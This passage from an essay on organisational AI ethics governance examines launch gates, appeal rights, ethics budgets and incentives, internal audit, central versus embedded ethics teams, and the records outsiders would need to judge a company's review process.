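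Fairness questions attached to a privacy review can easily become a formality. A privacy reviewer may not recognise a weak answer about fairness, and the data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues watched left the fairness section of a template blank. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, because a privacy form discourages teams from collecting the personal data that fairness tests need. The data scientist who added the questions wanted there to be a separate fairness assessment eventually.

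### Launch gates and appeals

When an ethics reviewer has no authority to stop a launch, the product goes ahead if people disagree or do nothing. Giving the reviewer that authority makes the product wait for approval, so the product manager has a reason to respond to the reviewer. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible-AI review had become "just another thing that teams have to go through", like the reviews for privacy, accessibility and security. Teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand.

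A launch gate can require only that a review took place, or it can depend on what the review found. Many companies could introduce the first kind without changing any product. The researcher who was told that no finding would affect a major launch worked at a company with well-defined release procedures. For a gate to turn test findings into product changes, the company has to specify which findings delay a launch, or let a reviewer decide.

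Gates also tend to come too late. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several ideas for AI products before anyone had built them. They rejected some mainly on ethical grounds and saw how to refine others. An early gate is attractive because dropping an idea at this stage wastes almost no work. For the same reason, these decisions are weak evidence of what the same people would do with a finished product and a launch date. A company would need a later gate too, since some faults appear only once there is a working model to test.

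The evidence for gates comes mostly from ethics workers who liked having them, along with a few examples such as Microsoft's delay of its synthetic voice product. None of it compares similar products launched with and without a gate. A gate may also become a formality, and you can't tell from the approval rate alone. If a reviewer has approved 300 launches in a row, the product teams may be fixing everything in advance, or the reviewer may have learned that refusing is pointless.

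Reviewers without the authority to stop a launch could still have a right to appeal above the product manager. There is very little evidence on formal appeals, but this right would give every reviewer a chance that some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees got only from sympathetic executives. For example, a reviewer could take the product manager's refusal to a named executive, who would have to decide within five working days and give written reasons. The launch would wait for that decision.

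The choice of executive who decides appeals matters more than the procedure. An executive who has promised investors a release date is under much the same pressure to release on time as the product manager. If the executive always sides with the product manager, reviewers will stop appealing, and the company can then report no unresolved ethical disputes even though reviewers still have objections.

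### Paying for the work and rewarding it

A gate that requires a team to run a test doesn't supply the people to run it. After the workshop at the start-up, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product improvements for limited time and resources. This is fairly discouraging, because the workshop had been designed to show where the two aims fit together. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) describes how privacy, when nobody has dedicated time for it, becomes a low priority that developers deal with after the design is finished.

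Time reserved for ethics work has to be long enough to include repairs, and it has to be protected from the product manager. Suppose ten engineers work on a feature for 12 weeks and the company reserves 5% of their time for ethics. That is six of their 120 weeks of work. If testing takes four, two remain to fix the faults it finds. The product manager will be most tempted to take the time back in the final month, when the launch is close and the faults are becoming clear. The reserve would be safer in a central budget that the manager can spend only on ethics work.

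Ahlawat and colleagues recommend giving the ethics team its own engineers for a related reason: product teams cooperate more readily when someone else does much of the work. But those engineers may not be able to change a model that belongs to another department, so they can end up doing yet more measurement. In either case, a company can report a generous ethics budget even if nearly all of it pays for forms and dashboards.

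Rewards could make product teams want to use the time. Companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had tried joint performance targets for ethics and product teams, and Deng, Yildirim and colleagues suggest counting fairness work in performance reviews. Such work often goes unrewarded. One of the privacy advocates interviewed for *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* by Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) said that privacy work did little for promotion or pay because it was not part of the job.

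The best test of rewards comes from software security. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 84 students in 14 teams on a university software course. Automatic scanners counted the security issues in each team's code, and the researchers divided the count by the number of lines to get a density. In the treatment group, a team earned bonus points when its density fell from one stage of the project to the next, and all its members shared the reward equally. The other teams had the same grading scheme without the bonus.

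The rewarded teams ended up with significantly fewer issues per line of code (*p* = 0.034), about a third fewer on the usual reading of the statistical model. Both groups' code grew at a similar rate, so the rewarded teams did not get this result by padding their programs with extra lines.

This is encouraging, but the scanners that measured the result also determined the reward, so some students may have learned to satisfy the scanners rather than write safer code. Rewarding improvement also means that a team that goes from ten issues per thousand lines to five earns a bonus, while a team that stays at two earns nothing, although its code was safer throughout. A team could deliberately leave some easy faults in its first version and collect the reward for removing them. Professional engineers with large bonuses at stake would have more reason to try this than students would.

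An ethics score often measures less than a security scan, which can at least identify many faults. A product manager in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues scored models' features from 1 to 10 and found that this worked because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". A feature without a fairness analysis scored badly, so a team could raise its score by adding the analysis without changing the feature. Other participants also used numbers to get engineers' attention, though they doubted that the numbers represented fairness well.

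Companies could instead reward results after release. In the model by Burnat and Davidson, a penalty for harm itself makes a vendor spend more on safety even when nobody can verify how careful it was. The in-house equivalent would be a bonus that a product manager loses if the product treats some users badly. But the harm may take two years to appear, and by then the manager may have been promoted for launching on time. The bonus would also give the manager a reason to discourage complaints.

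### Independent reporting and internal audit

Ethics staff can't push back very hard against the people who set their pay. With an independent reporting line, the head of the ethics team answers to someone who isn't responsible for the products and who also decides the team's budget and promotions. This independence is easy to fake, since a team that reports to the legal department on paper still depends on the head of product if that person can veto its budget. Some departments outside product also have their own interest in good news, as Google's global affairs division does.

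Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a further check, borrowed from banks and other large companies. An internal audit team evaluates how well a company manages its risks. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Many companies describe the arrangement as three lines:

1. Product teams build the product and are responsible for its risks.
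2. Specialists, such as a central AI ethics team, advise and challenge them.
3. Internal auditors check whether the other two are doing what they are supposed to do, and tell the board.

Auditors could pick 30 launches, compare the date of each fairness test with the date the design became final, and ask who approved any exceptions. They would not decide whether a product is fair. Schuett suggests that they attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents, because people under pressure to launch may comply with a safety policy only superficially. The board would then hear about such cases from someone other than the executives who want the launch.

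Research in other industries links internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is helpful but indirect, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and fraud is much easier to define than unfairness. Schuett argues his case without results from an AI company. He also acknowledges that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

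In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare what auditors could examine. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance, including launch gates and the power to override them, are cheaper and barely interrupt development. Gomez and colleagues expect these audits to stay valid for longer because governance changes slowly, but that is doubtful at companies that reorganise their safety teams as often as Google and OpenAI have. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so with yearly audits a lapse could go unnoticed for three releases in a row.

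Audits can also become a formality if auditors confirm that a procedure exists without checking whether it changed a decision. Auditors' usefulness is also limited by the board they report to. Schuett mentions that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information, and then had to resign. He doesn't claim that better information would have changed the outcome.

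Audit also depends on people being willing to talk. Ethics workers have described objecting to a launch as a risk to their careers. The policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) calls for stronger protection from companies and governments. Schuett proposes that internal auditors act as a contact point. An engineer whose manager threatens her for raising a concern could go to the auditors, who could take it to the board without making sensitive details public.

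None of these studies tested whether protection leads people to report more problems. A reporting line is of little use if the complaint goes back to the manager it concerns, or if the person who complained gets a poor performance review six months later. The company could check for retaliation by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of people who reported problems with those of similar colleagues. The groups would usually be small, so the comparison would catch only a strong pattern, and it can't work for anonymous reports.

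### Central, embedded or mixed teams?

The specialists' place in the organization affects all these remedies. The ratings in the table are inferences from the interviews and cases discussed so far, because no study has compared the three arrangements on similar products.

| | Central team | Embedded specialists | Central team with champions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, because specialists see many cases and learn from one another | High at first, but hard to keep up alone | High at the centre, basic in the product teams |
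| Independence | High if product leaders don't control its budget | Low if the product manager sets their pay | High at the centre, low among champions |
| Consistency | High | Low | Fairly high if the centre checks the champions' work |
| Knowledge of the product | Low | High | High, if champions pass on what they know |

Leaving product teams to themselves works badly. In a few cases that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about, product teams dealt with ethical problems without consulting the specialists because they believed they knew their own systems best. Some of their fixes missed the cause, and the ethics team had to redo them.

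Hardly any research covers champions for AI ethics, so most of what is known about champions, the product teams' own representatives, comes from security and privacy. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which collects advice from practitioners' webinars, recommends both champions and embedded security staff, partly because developers may not accept that security is their job. In *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams*, Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2023) found only 11 primary studies of security champions and extracted 32 actions for setting up a programme. This suggests that people know more about starting a programme than about whether it makes software safer.

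Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 privacy champions, who thought that discussing privacy during design reviews helped users more, and taught developers more, than general training did. This fits the weak results of diversity training. The champions disagreed about enforcement. Some thought developers would always choose the easy option unless senior management insisted, while others said that a rule without an explanation became a "box-ticking exercise". Both views could be true of the same rule, if the rule makes people act but they need an explanation to act sensibly.

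Champions also find it hard to be independent. One woman told Tahaei and colleagues that people sometimes overlooked her in meetings, so she sent her opinions to her director, who raised them for her. Another champion had left a job over privacy concerns about a project. These people were unusually committed, and others had nominated them for their work on privacy. A colleague who gets the title because nobody else wanted it will probably do less.

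The mixed arrangement still looks the most promising, partly because it adds staff time for ethics work. A company with ten ethics specialists and 40 product teams can't embed one in each. If every team has a champion who spends a tenth of the week on ethics, the company gains the equivalent of four more full-time staff, all of whom know their products. But champions should not have to refuse their own manager's launch. They can find problems and explain the product, while the central team keeps the authority to stop a launch and answers for the result. This combines clearly assigned responsibility with local adaptation, both of which had some success in older compliance work. The arrangement becomes ceremonial if managers appoint champions but don't give them time for the work.

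### Delay, ignorance and bad measures

Product managers have good reasons to dislike some of these remedies. Delay can hurt the public as well as the company, as when people with impaired speech had to wait for the full release of Microsoft's synthetic voice. Schuett accepts that audits would also cause delays, but thinks many would be in the developer's interest. He points out that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But one such loss doesn't show that reviews usually save companies more money than they cost.

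A company can reduce the total delay by matching the length of each review to the product's risk. Suppose it has 200 launches a year and review delays each by two weeks, for a total of 400 weeks. If the 20 riskiest launches instead get six weeks each, and the other 180 get an automatic test that takes one working day, the total falls to 156 weeks, and the risky products get three times as much review time. Product teams that describe their own launches have an obvious reason to call them low-risk, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the launches that passed the automatic test. Reviewers should face a deadline too. If they miss it, the case should go to an executive rather than be approved automatically, because automatic approval would encourage teams to overload the reviewers.

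Central staff often know too little about each system, as many ethics workers agree. This is a stronger reason to stop central staff from designing the fix than to stop them from blocking a launch. A reviewer doesn't need to understand every part of a speech model to see that its makers tested it on 200 colleagues and no one over 60. The product team could propose the test and the repair, and the central team could decide whether the evidence is good enough. A product manager who thinks the reviewer has misunderstood should have the same right of appeal as the reviewer.

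The objection about bad measures is the hardest to answer, because most of these remedies would make the problem worse. If a fairness test is poorly chosen, running it by default, tying bonuses to it and blocking launches that fail it will spread the mistake through the whole company. Ali and colleagues warn that universal thresholds could oversimplify complex judgements and create new harms, and that requiring every platform to collect demographic information could make matters worse.

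Companies can limit this damage by being strict only where they can define the harm, as with leaks of credit card numbers. Elsewhere, they could let the product team choose its test for the gate but require a written reason, although this leaves more room for evasion. Every mandatory measure could also expire on a set date unless someone shows that products that pass it treat people better than products that fail. Otherwise, a bad measure can last for years because nobody wants to be the person who weakened an ethics rule.

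### The records an outsider would need

An outsider can't judge any of this from an organisation chart. Five kinds of record would help, though a company could manipulate all of them.

| Record | What it would show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Launches reviewed, as a share of all launches | Whether products reach the process | Call risky launches "updates" or "experiments" that need no review |
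| Findings made while the design could still change | Whether reviews come early enough | Log trivial findings early and serious ones late |
| Changes required, and changes completed | Whether findings affect products | Require changes that the team had already planned |
| Exceptions granted, by whom and why | Who accepts a known risk | Relax the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Results after release | Whether users are better off | Pick a flattering measure, or make it hard to complain |

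Microsoft and others already publish counts of reviews, but readers also need the total number of launches to judge what share was reviewed. A company that reviews 2,000 launches could have made 2,100 or 20,000. It could also raise the count by dividing one product into ten features and reviewing each. The company should therefore keep its definition of a launch the same from year to year and publish how many launches it exempted.

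The most important fact about a finding is its date. It is better to test whether the team still had enough time and money to change the design than whether the design was still open. Any software can in theory change overnight, so a team can claim that a design was open the day before release. Version-control systems, which record who changed the code and when, could help an auditor check the dates on a form. The company should also sort findings by severity, using a scale that product teams don't control.

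Required changes need the same sorting, because otherwise rewording a warning would count as much as removing a dangerous feature. A low number isn't necessarily bad, because if early reviews work well, teams will avoid many problems before anyone has to require a change. Publishing the number may also tempt reviewers to demand changes for show. Completed changes matter more than required ones, particularly when a reviewer approves a launch on condition that the team fixes something later.

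Records of exceptions to the standard may be the most revealing. Companies will always need some exceptions, since a strict rule occasionally leads to a foolish decision. Each record should give the job title of the person who approved the exception, the risk they accepted and the date it ends. If one vice-president approves most of the exceptions just before launches, the board can ask that person why. A company that wants to avoid the question could have a junior employee sign, or rewrite the standard so that the product passes. Outsiders should therefore see changes to the standard alongside the exceptions.

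Results after release are the closest measure of what everyone cares about, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Complaints may rise because a product got worse, because more people use it, or because the company made complaining easier. Someone outside the product team should choose the measure before the launch and report it for each main group of users, along with the number of people in each group. Even then, a company can stop measuring after three months, before slow harms appear, or withdraw the product and leave it out of the figures.

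Gaming one of these figures often shows up in another. A company that calls its launches experiments will have few reviews but many complaints about unreviewed products. If it relaxes a rule, it will grant fewer exceptions, but results after release will stay the same or get worse. These checks fail if the same people write all the records, which is why Burnat and Davidson emphasize audits that the vendor doesn't control.

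An independent auditor wouldn't have to read every file to catch widespread fraud. Suppose a company has thousands of launches a year and 15% of its files give a false date for the fairness test. A random sample of 20 files would include at least one false date about 96% of the time. But if only 1% of the files were false, the same sample would include one only about 18% of the time.
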